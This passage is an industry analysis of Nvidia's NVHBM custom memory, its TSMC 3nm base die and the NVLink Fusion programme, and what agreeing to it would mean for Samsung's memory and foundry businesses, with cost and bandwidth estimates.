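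Marvell's and Nvidia's designs may differ less than their power figures do. Marvell's 70% saving applies only to the interface. If the interface uses about a fifth of all HBM power, cutting that power by 70% saves about 15% of the total, which is Nvidia's figure.

Based on Marvell's bandwidth figures, a serial link might need only a quarter of the edge space to carry the same traffic. The absolute numbers are harder to use. An HBM4 stack carries about 16 terabits per second over an estimated 8 millimetres of edge, or about 2 terabits per second per millimetre. Marvell gave a figure of 5 for the slower HBM of 2024, so it probably measured the edge differently.

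Counterpoint Research writes that Marvell specified the same architecture earlier and in more detail than Nvidia. Tom's Hardware complained at the time that Marvell had disclosed few details and had not given the width of the interface. Marvell clearly proposed a private, faster link to a redesigned base die first, but neither company has published enough to compare the two designs closely.

Memory makers were moving in the same direction. Tom's Hardware's *Micron's HBM4E heralds a new era of customized memory for AI GPUs* reports that, in the same month as Marvell's announcement, Micron was developing HBM4E with several customers, who could choose different configurations of the base die. At Hot Chips in 2026, Samsung proposed moving memory controllers and even some AI computation into the base die. Schilling (2026), in *Hot Chips 2026*, reports that Samsung sees the base die as essential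 to HBM's further development. Samsung therefore had no technical objection to a more capable base die, but the question of who designs and manufactures it is difficult for the company.

Nvidia is establishing one implementation for everyone who buys NVHBM, whereas Marvell and Micron promised to adapt HBM to each customer's chip. NVHBM is "custom" only in that it departs from JEDEC's specification. A single design saves each XPU company from having to develop and test its own base die, and it also gives Nvidia more influence. Weng sees this as an attempt to define how other companies' AI chips connect to memory and to each other.

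### NVLink Fusion

Companies can get NVHBM only through NVLink Fusion, Nvidia's programme for connecting other companies' chips to its own systems. NVLink is the network that joins Nvidia's GPUs within a rack so that they can work on one model together. A partner connects its XPU to this network by adding a small Nvidia chip, called a chiplet, to the XPU's package. According to NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3*, which draws on Nvidia's documents, up to 72 accelerators can connect, at up to 3.6 terabytes per second each. Partners can also use Nvidia's racks, with their power supply and cooling.

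In *NVIDIA Unveils NVHBM Memory To Turbocharge AI Chip Speeds By 30%*, Killian (2026) describes NVHBM as a technology that partners can license. Tom's Hardware points out in *Nvidia custom 'NVHBM' promises 30% higher bandwidth, 15% lower power* that it is not meant to replace standard HBM in the wider market. Nvidia did not say in its announcement whether a partner could adopt the memory without the NVLink network.

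The programme lets Nvidia earn money from chips that compete with its GPUs. The customer designs the compute die, and Nvidia can supply the network, the rack, the software and now the memory design. Counterpoint Research therefore sees NVHBM mainly as a commercial move into the business of Marvell and Broadcom, which help cloud companies design XPUs.

Five days after Nvidia announced NVHBM, the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek joined NVLink Fusion and said it would offer the platform to its own XPU customers, in a deal that includes $3.5 billion from Nvidia. Marvell is also in the programme, which leaves Broadcom as the only large design house whose XPUs do not come with an Nvidia connection. Counterpoint thinks this could hurt Broadcom, which has no comparable base die, but could also help it attract customers who want to avoid Nvidia.

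### Amazon and Trainium4

The first named partner is Annapurna Labs, the Amazon unit that designs Trainium AI chips. Amazon is also one of Nvidia's largest customers. In *Key takeaways*, a summary of the two companies' agreement, Amazon says it will install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028. It also says NVHBM "would give Trainium access to faster, more power-efficient memory".

Neither Nvidia nor Annapurna has confirmed which Trainium chip will use NVHBM. Nvidia announced that Annapurna will be the first to work on NVHBM and, separately, that Annapurna's chips will support NVLink Fusion from Trainium4 onwards. Some coverage combined the two statements. StorageReview's *NVIDIA NVHBM Moves the Memory Controller Into the HBM Stack* put Trainium4 "first in line" in its headline, and Counterpoint also links NVHBM to that chip. TechRadar noticed that the announcement did not make this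 connection. Annapurna's vice president, Nafea Bshara, referred only to "future AWS infrastructure designs", meaning those of Amazon's cloud business.

Amazon gave more details of Trainium4 at its re:Invent conference in December. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the chip will have five times the memory bandwidth of Trainium3 and twice the capacity, and that systems using it should enter production in the second half of 2027. *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, notes that the target a year earlier was four times the bandwidth. NVHBM could explain such an increase, but so could faster standard HBM, and neither article mentions NVHBM.

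智东西 also reports that NeuronLink, Amazon's own connection between chips, has doubled in bandwidth and that up to 1,152 Trainium4 chips can work as one system. An NVLink group has 72 accelerators, so Amazon evidently does not need NVLink for its largest Trainium4 systems. It may use Nvidia's technology in only some versions.

The best evidence about the memory itself is a Korea Economic Daily report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *Amazon in Talks With Samsung and SK Hynix for Next-Gen Memory*. At re:Invent, Bshara confirmed that Trainium4 will use HBM4 and HBM4E. Each chip is expected to carry eight stacks. Amazon was still negotiating with Samsung and SK Hynix and had signed no supply agreement. Shaik (2026) reports the same talks in *Even Amazon is in line to buy Samsung's HBM4 chips*.

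Bshara's remark makes NVHBM less likely in the first Trainium4 chips. To use HBM4, a chip needs a standard controller and PHY, which NVHBM removes. Amazon could still build a second version with Nvidia's link, and "HBM4E" might loosely include NVHBM, a custom form of it. NVHBM is at least as plausible in a later Trainium generation. The talks with Samsung are no evidence of demand for base dies made by TSMC, because Amazon may be buying standard HBM, which Samsung reportedly produces in-house.

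### Nvidia's own GPUs

Nvidia says NVHBM uses the same technology as its "future GPUs" but doesn't name the first one. The most likely candidate is Feynman, due in 2028. Mujtaba reports that Nvidia changed Feynman's roadmap entry from "next-gen HBM" to custom HBM at the GTC conference in March 2026. The two earlier designs, Rubin and Rubin Ultra, use HBM4 and HBM4E.

The roadmap predates the name NVHBM, and Nvidia has not confirmed that Feynman's memory is NVHBM. Mujtaba thought Feynman's memory might be a custom form of either HBM4E or its successor, HBM5. If it is based on HBM5, its base die could differ considerably from the one in the October report.

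The date matters to Samsung because Nvidia's GPUs would probably need far more NVHBM than the first partners' XPUs. If Feynman is the first GPU to use it, demand before 2028 would depend mostly on companies such as Amazon, none of which has yet named a chip that will contain it.

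## Why Nvidia wants one process for three suppliers

According to Chang's summary of the October report, Nvidia wants one process because the memory makers produce base dies differently, which leads to uneven performance even when they use the same design. A common process would also spare Nvidia from validating each supplier's version separately. Nvidia has not publicly given these reasons for choosing TSMC, but it describes a similar problem in its August technical post, where it writes that qualifying memory and integrating it into the package can delay custom accelerator projects.

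Using three processes for the three suppliers' base dies would be a problem largely because NVHBM puts Nvidia's controller into every one of them. Nvidia would need the same controller and the same link to work in all three processes. With standard HBM, each memory maker designs its own base die, as TrendForce's Wang told Zheng, but the processor's designer has to build the controller only once.

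### Moving a design to another foundry

A digital circuit such as a memory controller begins as code that describes what the circuit does in each clock cycle. Engineers can reuse this code at any foundry because it hardly depends on the process, but most of the later work is specific to one process.

Software first translates the code into standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits such as logic gates. Each process has its own cell library, and a cell in Samsung's 4nm library differs in size, speed and power from its TSMC counterpart, so the software has to select a new combination. The controller also needs blocks of SRAM, a fast on-chip memory, to hold its queue of requests. The dimensions and delays of these blocks also differ between processes.

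The software then places the cells and memory blocks and draws the wires between them. The layout must obey the foundry's design rules, such as the minimum width of a wire and the minimum spacing between wires. A layout that satisfies one foundry's rules will break another's, so engineers have to produce a new layout for each foundry.

Next, engineers check that every signal arrives before the clock cycle ends, at high and low temperatures and voltages, and with the slowest and fastest transistors the factory is likely to produce. If a signal arrives late, they swap or move cells. This can delay other signals, so they repeat the checks until the whole design passes.

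The PHY is harder to move because much of it is analogue. Its circuits have to produce and recognise small voltages at exact moments, which depends on the behaviour of individual transistors. Engineers draw these circuits largely by hand for one process and redraw them for the next. The timing margins are small. In a 3nm chip-to-chip interface that TSMC presented in 2025, each wire carries 32 gigabits per second, so each bit lasts about 31 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), and the receiver has only 19 of them to read it reliably.

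Simulation does not capture all of this, so designers usually order a test chip with the PHY and some memory blocks before they commit to the full product. The foundry needs months to make it. If measurements reveal a fault, the engineers correct the design and may have to order another test chip.

In NVHBM, the PHY is probably the hardest part to move, especially since a narrower link has to run each wire faster. The area around the TSVs is also difficult. These metal columns strain the surrounding silicon and change how nearby transistors behave, and each foundry makes TSVs differently and has its own rules for the space around them. The controller accounts for much of the new circuitry, but it is easier to move because most of it starts as code.

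Samsung and TSMC will both make Tesla's AI5 processor, an arrangement Tom's Hardware calls "rather unusual" for a complex chip. The two versions will differ slightly because the foundries "translate designs to physical form differently", Elon Musk wrote in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Musk confirms Tesla AI5 and AI6 will be made at both Samsung*. Musk wants Tesla's software to work identically on both. Nvidia would need a closer match for NVHBM, because the same XPU has to exchange signals with every supplier's base die at full speed.

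Moving a design between closely related processes at one foundry takes much less work. N3P, a later version of TSMC's 3nm process, keeps the design rules of the earlier N3E and can reuse its circuit blocks, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm update*. AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Process Technology* reports that moving from TSMC's 5nm process to its 4nm one also takes little effort. TSMC's 12nm and 3nm processes differ much more, so a design moving between them would need new cells and a new layout. Nvidia would therefore gain little if its suppliers all chose TSMC but used different generations, which also supports Huang's account that Nvidia asked all three for 3nm.

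### Three base dies or one

Suppose Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron supply NVHBM for two different XPUs. The table compares the work needed when each supplier uses its own process and when all three use the same base die.

| Item to develop or test | Three processes | One common base die |
|---|---|---|
| Code for the controller | 1 | 1 |
| Physical versions of the controller | 3 | 1 |
| Versions of the base die's PHY | 3 | 1 |
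| Pairings of an XPU's link with a PHY version | 6 | 2 |
| Pairings of an XPU with a supplier's finished stack | 6 | 6 |

The last row does not change because each supplier still makes its own core dies and assembles its own stacks, and either step can introduce faults. Every supplier's HBM would therefore still need to be qualified, even with a common base die.

However, the remaining tests could become easier. If SK Hynix's stack passes and Samsung's fails with the same base die, engineers can focus on Samsung's core dies and assembly. With two different base dies, they would also have to consider the controller and the PHY.

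Qualifying HBM can take months. Samsung sent Nvidia HBM4 samples in July 2025, and they had passed early prototype and quality tests by late August, according to South Korean reports summarised in TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Plans 2027 HBM Logic Die Design* (2025). According to the same reports, Nvidia was expected to finish its final tests only in the first quarter of 2026, about half a year or more after the samples arrived. A fault in the base die could add months, because the foundry would have to make a corrected version.

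The example assumes that one base die fits all three suppliers' core dies, which is uncertain. The TSVs in the core dies have to line up with the connections on the base die, and the suppliers don't all arrange their TSVs the same way. Samsung, for instance, quadrupled its number of TSVs for HBM4. Nvidia would have to get the suppliers to agree on one arrangement or let TSMC make a variant of the base die for each. The variants could still share the controller and the PHY, so Nvidia would keep most of the saving. Nvidia promises "a standard NVHBM implementation", which could describe either approach.

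### Why the slowest stack sets the speed

Uneven memory costs more performance than the average suggests. Take an XPU with eight stacks, six of which deliver 4 terabytes per second and two 3.5. Together they could deliver 31. The XPU normally spreads a model's weights evenly over the stacks so that it can read from all of them at once. If the weights take up 96 gigabytes, each stack holds 12:

fast stack: 12 GB ÷ 4,000 GB/s = 3.0 milliseconds

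slow stack: 12 GB ÷ 3,500 GB/s ≈ 3.4 milliseconds

The XPU needs all the weights before it can finish the token, so it waits for the slow stacks. The eight stacks then deliver only 28 terabytes per second, the same as eight slow ones, which wastes about a tenth of their total bandwidth. The designer could put less data in the slow stacks, but the software would then need a different data layout for every mixture of suppliers.

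A manufacturer can avoid this by fitting each package with stacks from a single supplier, but the same problem then arises between packages in a rack. When many XPUs share one model, they exchange results after each step, so those with slow memory hold up the rest. The manufacturer could also sort the XPUs by memory speed and sell them as separate products, but it would then have to match supply and demand for each one. Giving every XPU one rated speed that all the suppliers can reach is simpler, but leaves the faster suppliers' extra speed unused.

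A common base die gives every stack the same link and controller, but the core dies must also deliver data fast enough. If one supplier's core dies are too slow, its stacks will still be slower than the others.

### What a 3nm process offers

Nvidia could in principle have chosen an older process for all three suppliers. In 2024, TSMC offered two for HBM4 base dies, a cheaper 12nm-class process and a 5nm process for customers that wanted more logic and lower power (TechPowerUp, 2024).

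TSMC's published figures, which AnandTech has collected, give a rough measure of the gain. The 12nm process is an improved version of the 16nm one, so the comparison can start there:

| Move between TSMC processes | Power at the same speed | Logic density |
|---|---|---|
| 16nm to 7nm | 60% less | About 3.3 times |
| 7nm to 5nm | 30% less | 1.8 times |
| 5nm to 3nm (N3E) | 32% less | 1.6 times |

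Multiplying the steps gives 9.6 times the original density (3.3 × 1.8 × 1.6, before rounding) and about 19% of the original power (0.40 × 0.70 × 0.68). The true gap between 12nm and 3nm is smaller, because 12nm already improves on 16nm and no real design achieves every advertised gain in full. Still, a controller that would fill much of a 12nm base die might take up only a small part of a 3nm one.

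The advantage over 4nm is much smaller. TSMC's 4nm process is based on its 5nm one, so the last row of the table is a fair upper estimate of the gain. TSMC claims that moving from 5nm to 3nm cuts power use by over 30% and raises speed by about 20%. These figures do not apply to Samsung's own 4nm process.

Some parts of the base die shrink less than others. An SRAM cell takes up 0.021 square micrometres in both N5 and N3E, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution*. If SRAM filled half of a 5nm controller and the other half shrank by 37.5%, moving to N3E would reduce the controller's area by only 19%. The TSVs and much of the PHY also shrink little. The base die cannot be much smaller than the core dies it carries, so Nvidia would gain room for more circuits but not a smaller, cheaper die.

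TSMC's figures for whole base dies are therefore more modest. TrendForce's *TSMC Unveils Custom C-HBM4E Details* (2025) reports that the N3P process lowers the operating voltage to 0.75 volts and makes the base die twice as power-efficient as one made on a DRAM process. TSMC's figure for its 12nm process is 1.5 times, so moving from 12nm to N3P would save about a quarter of the energy (1 − 1.5 ÷ 2), whereas the table suggests a saving of about 80% for logic. The difference probably comes from the wires, TSVs and PHYs, which use much of a base die's energy and gain less from smaller transistors. Nvidia's controller is mostly logic, so it should gain more than the rest of the die.

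The link benefits from newer processes too. TSMC's 3nm interface carries 10.5 terabits per second per millimetre of chip edge. An HBM4 stack at its standard rate delivers about 16.4 terabits per second, which would need 1.6 millimetres of edge at that density. If TSMC's figure counts traffic in both directions, reads alone would need about 3 millimetres, still well below the estimated 8 for standard HBM4. Nvidia's link may perform differently, and similar designs might work on older processes, so these figures do not prove that NVHBM needs 3nm.

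Before Nvidia announced the NVHBM base die, TSMC was already offering a very similar one. The custom HBM4E base die it presented at the Amsterdam conference in November 2025 uses N3P, contains the memory controller and has a custom PHY. TrendForce wrote in August 2025 that SK Hynix would also use TSMC's 3nm process to support Nvidia's custom HBM4E from the second half of 2027. If that plan held, Nvidia already had one supplier on 3nm, and moving the other two to it was the easiest way to get a common process.

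TSMC is also a more acceptable choice for all three suppliers than Samsung's foundry. With Samsung's foundry, SK Hynix and Micron would have had to buy a central part of their product from a competitor in memory. TSMC does not compete with them, although the 3D DRAM project that Seo reports could change this.

### Why the core dies as well

The reported request for sixth-generation DRAM follows from the same aim. Nvidia can adjust the controller's timing to each supplier's DRAM, but stacks made with an older, slower generation would still perform worse, however good the base die. They might also use more power and run hotter, and the package designer would have to plan for the hottest version.

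Nvidia's request for 1c DRAM would standardize the core dies less than its request for TSMC's 3nm process would standardize the base dies. TSMC would make all the base dies with the same process, but Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron each develop their own DRAM. Their versions of 1c differ in their cells, speed and yield (the share of chips that work). The core dies would become more similar but not interchangeable.

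SK Hynix seems to have planned to use 1c DRAM anyway. TrendForce, citing the Chosun Daily, reported that the company was expected to use 1c core dies in HBM4E and was considering TSMC's 3nm process for the base dies.

### Bargaining power

Interchangeable suppliers would also help Nvidia negotiate lower prices. A supplier with distinctly faster memory can charge more for it, and a customer that has designed its chip around one supplier's stack cannot easily switch. With the same controller and link in every stack, Nvidia could move orders to whichever supplier offered the best price. Samsung would lose most of the advantage of making a more advanced base die than its rivals.

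Nvidia has publicly cited engineering effort, time to market and supply, but not bargaining power. The evidence that it also wants more bargaining power comes from unnamed sources. In August 2025, the Korea Economic Daily reported that Nvidia would design its own base die from the second half of 2027. Industry sources told the newspaper that Nvidia wanted to control its costs and limit the negotiating power of SK Hynix and TSMC, according to TrendForce. Nvidia announced its own base-die design a year later, which confirmed what the sources had said about its plans but not about its motives.

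Part of that account also fits poorly with the October report. In 2025, the sources expected Nvidia to diversify where it bought base dies, which would have weakened TSMC's position. Nvidia has now reportedly asked every supplier to use TSMC, which gives it more power over the memory makers but makes it more dependent on its main foundry. The engineering reasons explain this choice better than a wish to weaken both the memory makers and TSMC.

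How much Nvidia gains in negotiations also depends on spare capacity. Suppose it needs 100 units of memory and each of the three suppliers can deliver 40. If it dropped one, it would get only 80, so it cannot credibly threaten to do so, however similar their products are. If it needed only 75, it could drop any one of them. HBM has been closer to the first case. SK Hynix described its output as fully booked in 2024, and Micron was the first to announce that it had sold out in 2025. Interchangeability would be worth more to Nvidia once supply catches up with demand.

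### More memory suppliers, one source of base dies

Nvidia lists "supply resiliency" among the benefits of NVHBM. This is reasonable for the DRAM if the other memory makers have spare capacity when one fails to deliver.

Under the reported arrangement, a problem with TSMC's 3nm production would interrupt the base dies of all three suppliers, whereas with standard HBM4, a problem at TSMC would interrupt only SK Hynix's. A serious design fault in Nvidia's controller could also affect every stack, whoever made the DRAM.

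This objection is weaker for a company that already depends on TSMC for its processors and CoWoS packaging, because it would have little use for extra memory stacks if TSMC stopped production entirely. The dependence matters more when only the 3nm lines have trouble, or when another foundry makes the XPU. The second case may become more common. *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key* (Lee, 2026) reports that Amazon and Google are considering Samsung as a contract manufacturer. If Amazon, Nvidia's first NVHBM partner, moved an XPU to Samsung to avoid a shortage at TSMC, using an NVHBM base die made by TSMC would leave it partly dependent on TSMC.

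Tesla accepted the extra work of using two foundries partly because it wanted manufacturing capacity in the United States and a competitor to counterbalance TSMC, according to TechInsights' *Samsung and Tesla’s $16.5B Deal*. A second foundry does not necessarily lower the price, though. Hsiao questions whether it would for base dies, and the cost of a second physical design is one reason to doubt it.

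Samsung's reported 2nm backup would give NVHBM a second source, but Nvidia would have to verify another controller layout and another PHY. It would have to do most of that work before a shortage began, because a new version could take many months to design, manufacture and qualify.

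## Why Samsung would agree, and what it gives up and keeps

Samsung would need its own reasons to accept the single process Nvidia wants. It can already make an advanced base die itself, and as late as September it was telling investors that this ability would become more valuable as memory became more customised.

### Making every layer in-house

Samsung makes both the core dies and the base dies of its HBM4, and stacks and bonds them on its own packaging lines. Its engineers can adjust the two types of die together without showing DRAM details to another company. Samsung also decides how much factory capacity the base dies get and keeps the profit that would otherwise go to an outside foundry.

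Samsung was already offering a broader version of this model in 2023. KED Global's *Samsung Elec to provide HBM3, packaging service to Nvidia* describes a "turnkey" service that combined foundry work, HBM and packaging. An industry source told the outlet that chip companies had a lot of trouble finding a separate contractor for each.

At Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026, Samsung showcased its 4nm base-die wafers at the front of its booth, beside the HBM4 chips for Nvidia's new Vera Rubin platform, according to Financial News' *Samsung Electronics unveils HBM4E for the first time* (2026). In July, Li's *Samsung's HBM4 comeback hinges on one chip-level advantage* (2026) described HBM4 as a test of whether Samsung's memory, logic, foundry and packaging businesses could finally work as one platform.

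Samsung's own plans keep the base die in-house through HBM5, so NVHBM would be an exception:

| Product | Core dies | Base die | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 | 1c DRAM | Samsung 4nm | Mass production since February 2026 |
| HBM4E | 1c DRAM | Samsung 4nm | Samples since May 2026, mass production planned for the first half of 2027 |
| NVHBM | 1c DRAM (reported) | TSMC 3nm (reported) | No date |
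| HBM5 | Not given | Samsung 2nm | Mock-up shown in 2026 |

The NVHBM row follows the October report. The processes for the other products come from TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Eyes 2nm Base Die for HBM5, 1d DRAM HBM5E* (2026). In the same article, Samsung's head of memory development, Hwang Sang-jun, says HBM5E will need a newer DRAM process because HBM's performance targets make leading-edge processes unavoidable, despite their higher cost. Nvidia could use the same argument against a 4nm base die for NVHBM.

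It is less clear that the in-house model saves money. Tech Times' *Samsung Pursues Nvidia HBM4E Supply and LP40 Foundry Work After Seoul Bilateral* (2026) puts the extra manufacturing cost of a TSMC base die at roughly 30%, without giving a source. SemiAnalysis, by contrast, considers Samsung's HBM4 base die the most expensive of the three suppliers'. Both could be right, because Samsung avoids paying another foundry's profit margin but chose a more advanced process than SK Hynix, with more expensive wafers.

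### Late approvals from Nvidia

In August 2023, Samsung and Nvidia were testing Samsung's HBM3 and a packaging service for Nvidia's H100 processor. KED Global reported that industry sources expected a deal around the end of that year, but Nvidia didn't approve the memory until later.

Samsung did no better with the next generation, HBM3E. By November 2024, Nvidia had reportedly been testing it for more than a year, and it was unclear when the tests would end. asiae.co.kr mentions rumours that the companies disagreed about yield and heat. On 23 November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia would move as quickly as possible to approve the memory and was considering both the 8-layer and 12-layer versions.

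By then, Samsung had decided it could work with TSMC if a customer wanted it to. Its foundry had moved to a new transistor design, gate-all-around, with its 3nm process, but yields fell short of expectations and it lost ground in the competition for customers. In the second quarter of 2024, it had 11.5% of the foundry market and TSMC had 62.3%. According to asiae.co.kr, Samsung appears to have thought that using TSMC would reassure customers worried about yield.

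A TSMC base die would not have solved every problem with HBM3E. The base die of that generation was a simple chip, and faults in the core dies or the bonding can also cause low yields and overheating. The offer made more sense for later generations with more logic in the base die, but Samsung still chose its own foundry for HBM4.

Nvidia approved Samsung's 12-layer HBM3E in 2025, after several attempts and 18 months after Samsung unveiled the part, according to Shanthi M's *Samsung Passes Nvidia Test*. Observers expected Samsung's HBM3E sales to Nvidia to remain limited because SK Hynix and Micron had already won approval, according to Longport's *Nvidia Greenlights Samsung's AI Chip Technology, Sets Stage For HBM4 Battle*. By the end of October 2025, Samsung was officially supplying HBM3E to Nvidia and other large customers, Financial News reported in *"Thank You, Memory" Samsung Electronics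 Achieves Highest-Ever Quarterly Revenue* (2025).

Samsung did much better with HBM4. Nvidia wanted more than 10 gigabits per second per pin, above the standard rate of 8, and Samsung's chips reached 11.7. Samsung began mass production in February 2026 and was shipping HBM4 for Vera Rubin by March.

Samsung's delays with HBM3E showed how much a supplier loses by arriving third, which is a reason to accept Nvidia's design early. But Samsung had just shown with HBM4 that a base die from its own foundry could satisfy Nvidia, so if it agreed to use TSMC, it did not do so as a last resort.

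### The June 2026 talks

On 8 June, Jun Young-hyun, the head of Samsung's chip business, met Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in Seoul. They discussed that year's deliveries of HBM4 and a server memory module, then HBM4E and HBM5, according to Tech Times. Jun called it the best conversation the two companies had ever had. A few hours earlier, Huang had described SK Hynix as Nvidia's largest memory partner, and Jun answered that Samsung would prove itself through results.

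Samsung had sent Nvidia its first HBM4E samples ten days before the meeting. The samples used Samsung's 4nm base die and ran at 14 gigabits per second per pin, or 3.6 terabytes per second per stack. Nvidia unveiled NVHBM less than three months later, and custom HBM had been on its roadmap since March. Samsung may therefore have known that Nvidia wanted a different base die, but the published account of the meeting does not mention NVHBM.

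The talks also covered foundry work. Samsung already makes Nvidia's Groq 3, a chip for running AI models, and was a candidate to make its successor, the LP40. These orders could matter more to the foundry than base dies. TrendForce gives the Groq 3 an area of more than 700 square millimetres, so that only about 64 fit on a wafer. If a base die measures 140 square millimetres, which is an assumption, about 450 fit. One million Groq 3 chips would then need as many wafers as 7 million base dies, before allowing for faulty chips:

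1,000,000 ÷ 64 × 450 ≈ 7,000,000

Even Samsung's foundry business therefore had a reason to stay on good terms with Nvidia. Nobody has reported that Nvidia linked the LP40 to the choice of base die, and outsiders would struggle to see such a link. But Samsung has less reason to fight over the base die, a smaller chip, if it hopes to win a large processor order.

### Did Samsung have an advantage in NVHBM?

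Two days after Nvidia unveiled NVHBM, Shaik (2026) suggested in *Samsung has an advantage over its rivals to supply NVHBM chips* that Samsung could beat SK Hynix and Micron to supply it for Rubin Ultra, the design that follows Rubin. It is doubtful that Rubin Ultra will use NVHBM, because Nvidia's roadmap introduces custom HBM only with Feynman, a later design.

Shaik points to Samsung's production of HBM4 for Vera Rubin. This shows that Samsung can meet Nvidia's requirements, but it barely distinguishes Samsung from its competitors, because Tech Times reported in June that all three suppliers were producing HBM4 for the platform. Samsung was also only a few weeks ahead with HBM4E samples.

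Samsung's own foundry looked like a better reason to expect an advantage. Samsung could have built Nvidia's controller into a base die on its own advanced process, without depending on TSMC. If the October report is right, Samsung loses this advantage for NVHBM, because all three suppliers would use a base die made by TSMC. SK Hynix would also have more experience working with TSMC.

The reported request for 1c DRAM, however, may favor Samsung. Samsung has been mass-producing 1c core dies for HBM4 since February, whereas SK Hynix was expected to introduce them in HBM4E, so Samsung has had more time to find faults and raise yields. With every supplier using the same base die, better core dies and bonding would matter more. Samsung might still have an advantage, but it would come from its memory business rather than from combining memory with its foundry.

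### How much money is at stake

Samsung, TSMC and Nvidia have not published prices for the base die or the finished stack, so any estimate has to rest on assumptions. Suppose a 3nm wafer costs $20,000 and holds 450 base dies, of which 80% work:

$20,000 ÷ (450 × 0.80) ≈ $56 per working base die

If a finished stack sells for $600, the base die accounts for about 9% of the price. The other $544 pays for the core dies, bonding, testing and Samsung's profit. The next table shows how the share changes with the price of the stack, and what happens if the base die costs about twice as much because of low yields, extra tests or a fee for Nvidia's design.

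| Assumed price of the stack | Share of a $56 base die | Share of a $110 base die |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | 14% | 28% |
| $600 | 9% | 18% |
| $1,000 | 6% | 11% |

The base die is the smaller part in every case. The lower rows may be more realistic, because memory prices have been rising quickly. Samsung's average DRAM price rose 20% in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to a transcript of its results call in Eastmoney's (东方财富网) *三星电子财报会实录* (2026).

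Samsung would not lose the full $56 either, because it would no longer have to make the die. If Tech Times's 30% figure is roughly right, an equivalent die from Samsung's own foundry would cost about $43 (56 ÷ 1.3), so buying from TSMC would add $13 per stack. Samsung might recover some of this by charging Nvidia more. If Nvidia bought the base dies itself, Samsung would not bear the extra cost.

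The amounts look different relative to the foundry's revenue. Samsung's chip division had third-quarter revenue of 147.1 trillion won, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). Memory brought in 140.7 trillion of this, Kwon Seo-a (권서아, 2026) reports in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*. That leaves 6.4 trillion won, or about $4.8 billion, for the foundry and System LSI, which designs Samsung's own logic chips.

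Suppose Samsung sold 10 million NVHBM stacks a year, which is also an assumption. The base dies would be worth $560 million, about 3% of a year's revenue for the foundry and System LSI at the third-quarter rate. The rest of the stacks would be worth $5.4 billion, about 1.3% of a year's memory revenue. The memory business would therefore have about ten times as much money at stake, though a smaller share of its revenue.

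### Accept, refuse or press for its own process

If Samsung refused Nvidia's terms, it could still sell standard HBM and other DRAM, and it would have little trouble finding buyers in the current shortage. On its results call on 29 October, Samsung said it had already sold all the HBM it can supply in 2027 at its target prices, and that customers were asking for more. It also had long-term memory contracts with ten large customers and was negotiating with ten others. It expected the shortage to last through 2028.

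Refusing would not leave Samsung's DRAM factories idle, but it would give SK Hynix and Micron a head start in a product that Nvidia may later use in its own GPUs. If Samsung changed its mind in 2028, it would have to qualify its product while its rivals were already shipping theirs, as it did with HBM3E.

A less drastic option was for Samsung to offer NVHBM base dies from its own foundry, using either its 4nm process, which already works for HBM4, or the 2nm process it is preparing for HBM5. Either would have required a separate version of Nvidia's controller and PHY, which a common process would avoid. The 2nm process would have matched Nvidia's wish for more advanced logic, but Samsung has not yet mass-produced a 2nm base die.

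Whether it was worth pressing depends on how likely Nvidia was to give the order to someone else. Take the $13 per stack that Samsung would save with its own base die. If it lost the order and had to sell the same DRAM elsewhere for 10% less than the $544, it would lose about $54 per stack. Pressing would pay off only if the probability of losing the order were below about 19%:

13 ÷ (13 + 54) ≈ 0.19

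If Samsung found no other buyer and half of the $544 was profit, it would lose $272, and pressing would make sense only if the chance of losing the order was below about 5%. If it could sell the DRAM elsewhere for the same price, losing the order would cost it nothing in the short run, and pressing would make sense whatever the odds.

The last case may be closest to today's market, so immediate memory profits alone are less likely to explain Samsung's reported agreement. Nvidia also needs every supplier during a shortage, so Samsung should have been able to bargain. It may have done so, since the reported terms cover only NVHBM and Samsung is studying whether to use its own foundry as a backup. Nobody has reported what price or volume Nvidia offered in return.

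Longer-term interests explain the agreement better. Supplying the first NVHBM products would make it easier for Samsung to supply the next ones, and good relations with Nvidia could help with the LP40. Samsung had also only recently caught up in HBM. Its goal for the second half of 2026 was to raise its share of the HBM market to match its share of the whole DRAM market, and according to Kwon Seo-a, it considers that goal met in the third quarter. A dispute over the base die would have put some of this progress at risk.

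Samsung has a further reason to accept if its foundry is full. The $13 saving assumes that the foundry has room to make the extra base dies. If it doesn't, every wafer of base dies takes the place of a wafer for a paying customer, and Samsung also gives up the profit on that wafer. Buying base dies from TSMC can then make sense even if they cost more than Samsung's own.

### The case that this is a setback

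On 31 July, Joseph Chen (2026) published a DIGITIMES analysis titled *Samsung's HBM4 base die is the foundry weapon TSMC and Intel can't copy*. Less than three months later, Samsung had reportedly agreed to buy, or at least use, a TSMC-made base die for Nvidia's new memory.

The choice would be especially awkward because Samsung would keep the relatively simple base dies for standard HBM, while TSMC would get one with a complete memory controller and a fast new link. As more logic moves into the base die, foundries build their reputations on this kind of work. Chen argued in a 5 September commentary for a Taiwanese outlet that Samsung's one-stop service loses its appeal if customers would rather combine parts from different companies to get the best performance and yield.

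Nvidia's decision could also influence Samsung's other foundry customers. A company considering Samsung's 2nm process for a processor might wonder why Samsung's own memory business uses TSMC for a demanding part. Samsung could reply that Nvidia chose the foundry, but Nvidia is the most important buyer of AI memory.

Samsung's largest potential loss would come later. If Nvidia's GPUs start using NVHBM with Feynman in 2028, NVHBM could go from an apparent exception to one of Samsung's largest HBM products. If Nvidia then also wants TSMC for the HBM5 generation, Samsung's planned 2nm base die would lose its most valuable customer before production was fully under way. Samsung's foundry would lose volume and some of the experience that helps raise yields on a new process.

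### The case that it is a limited concession

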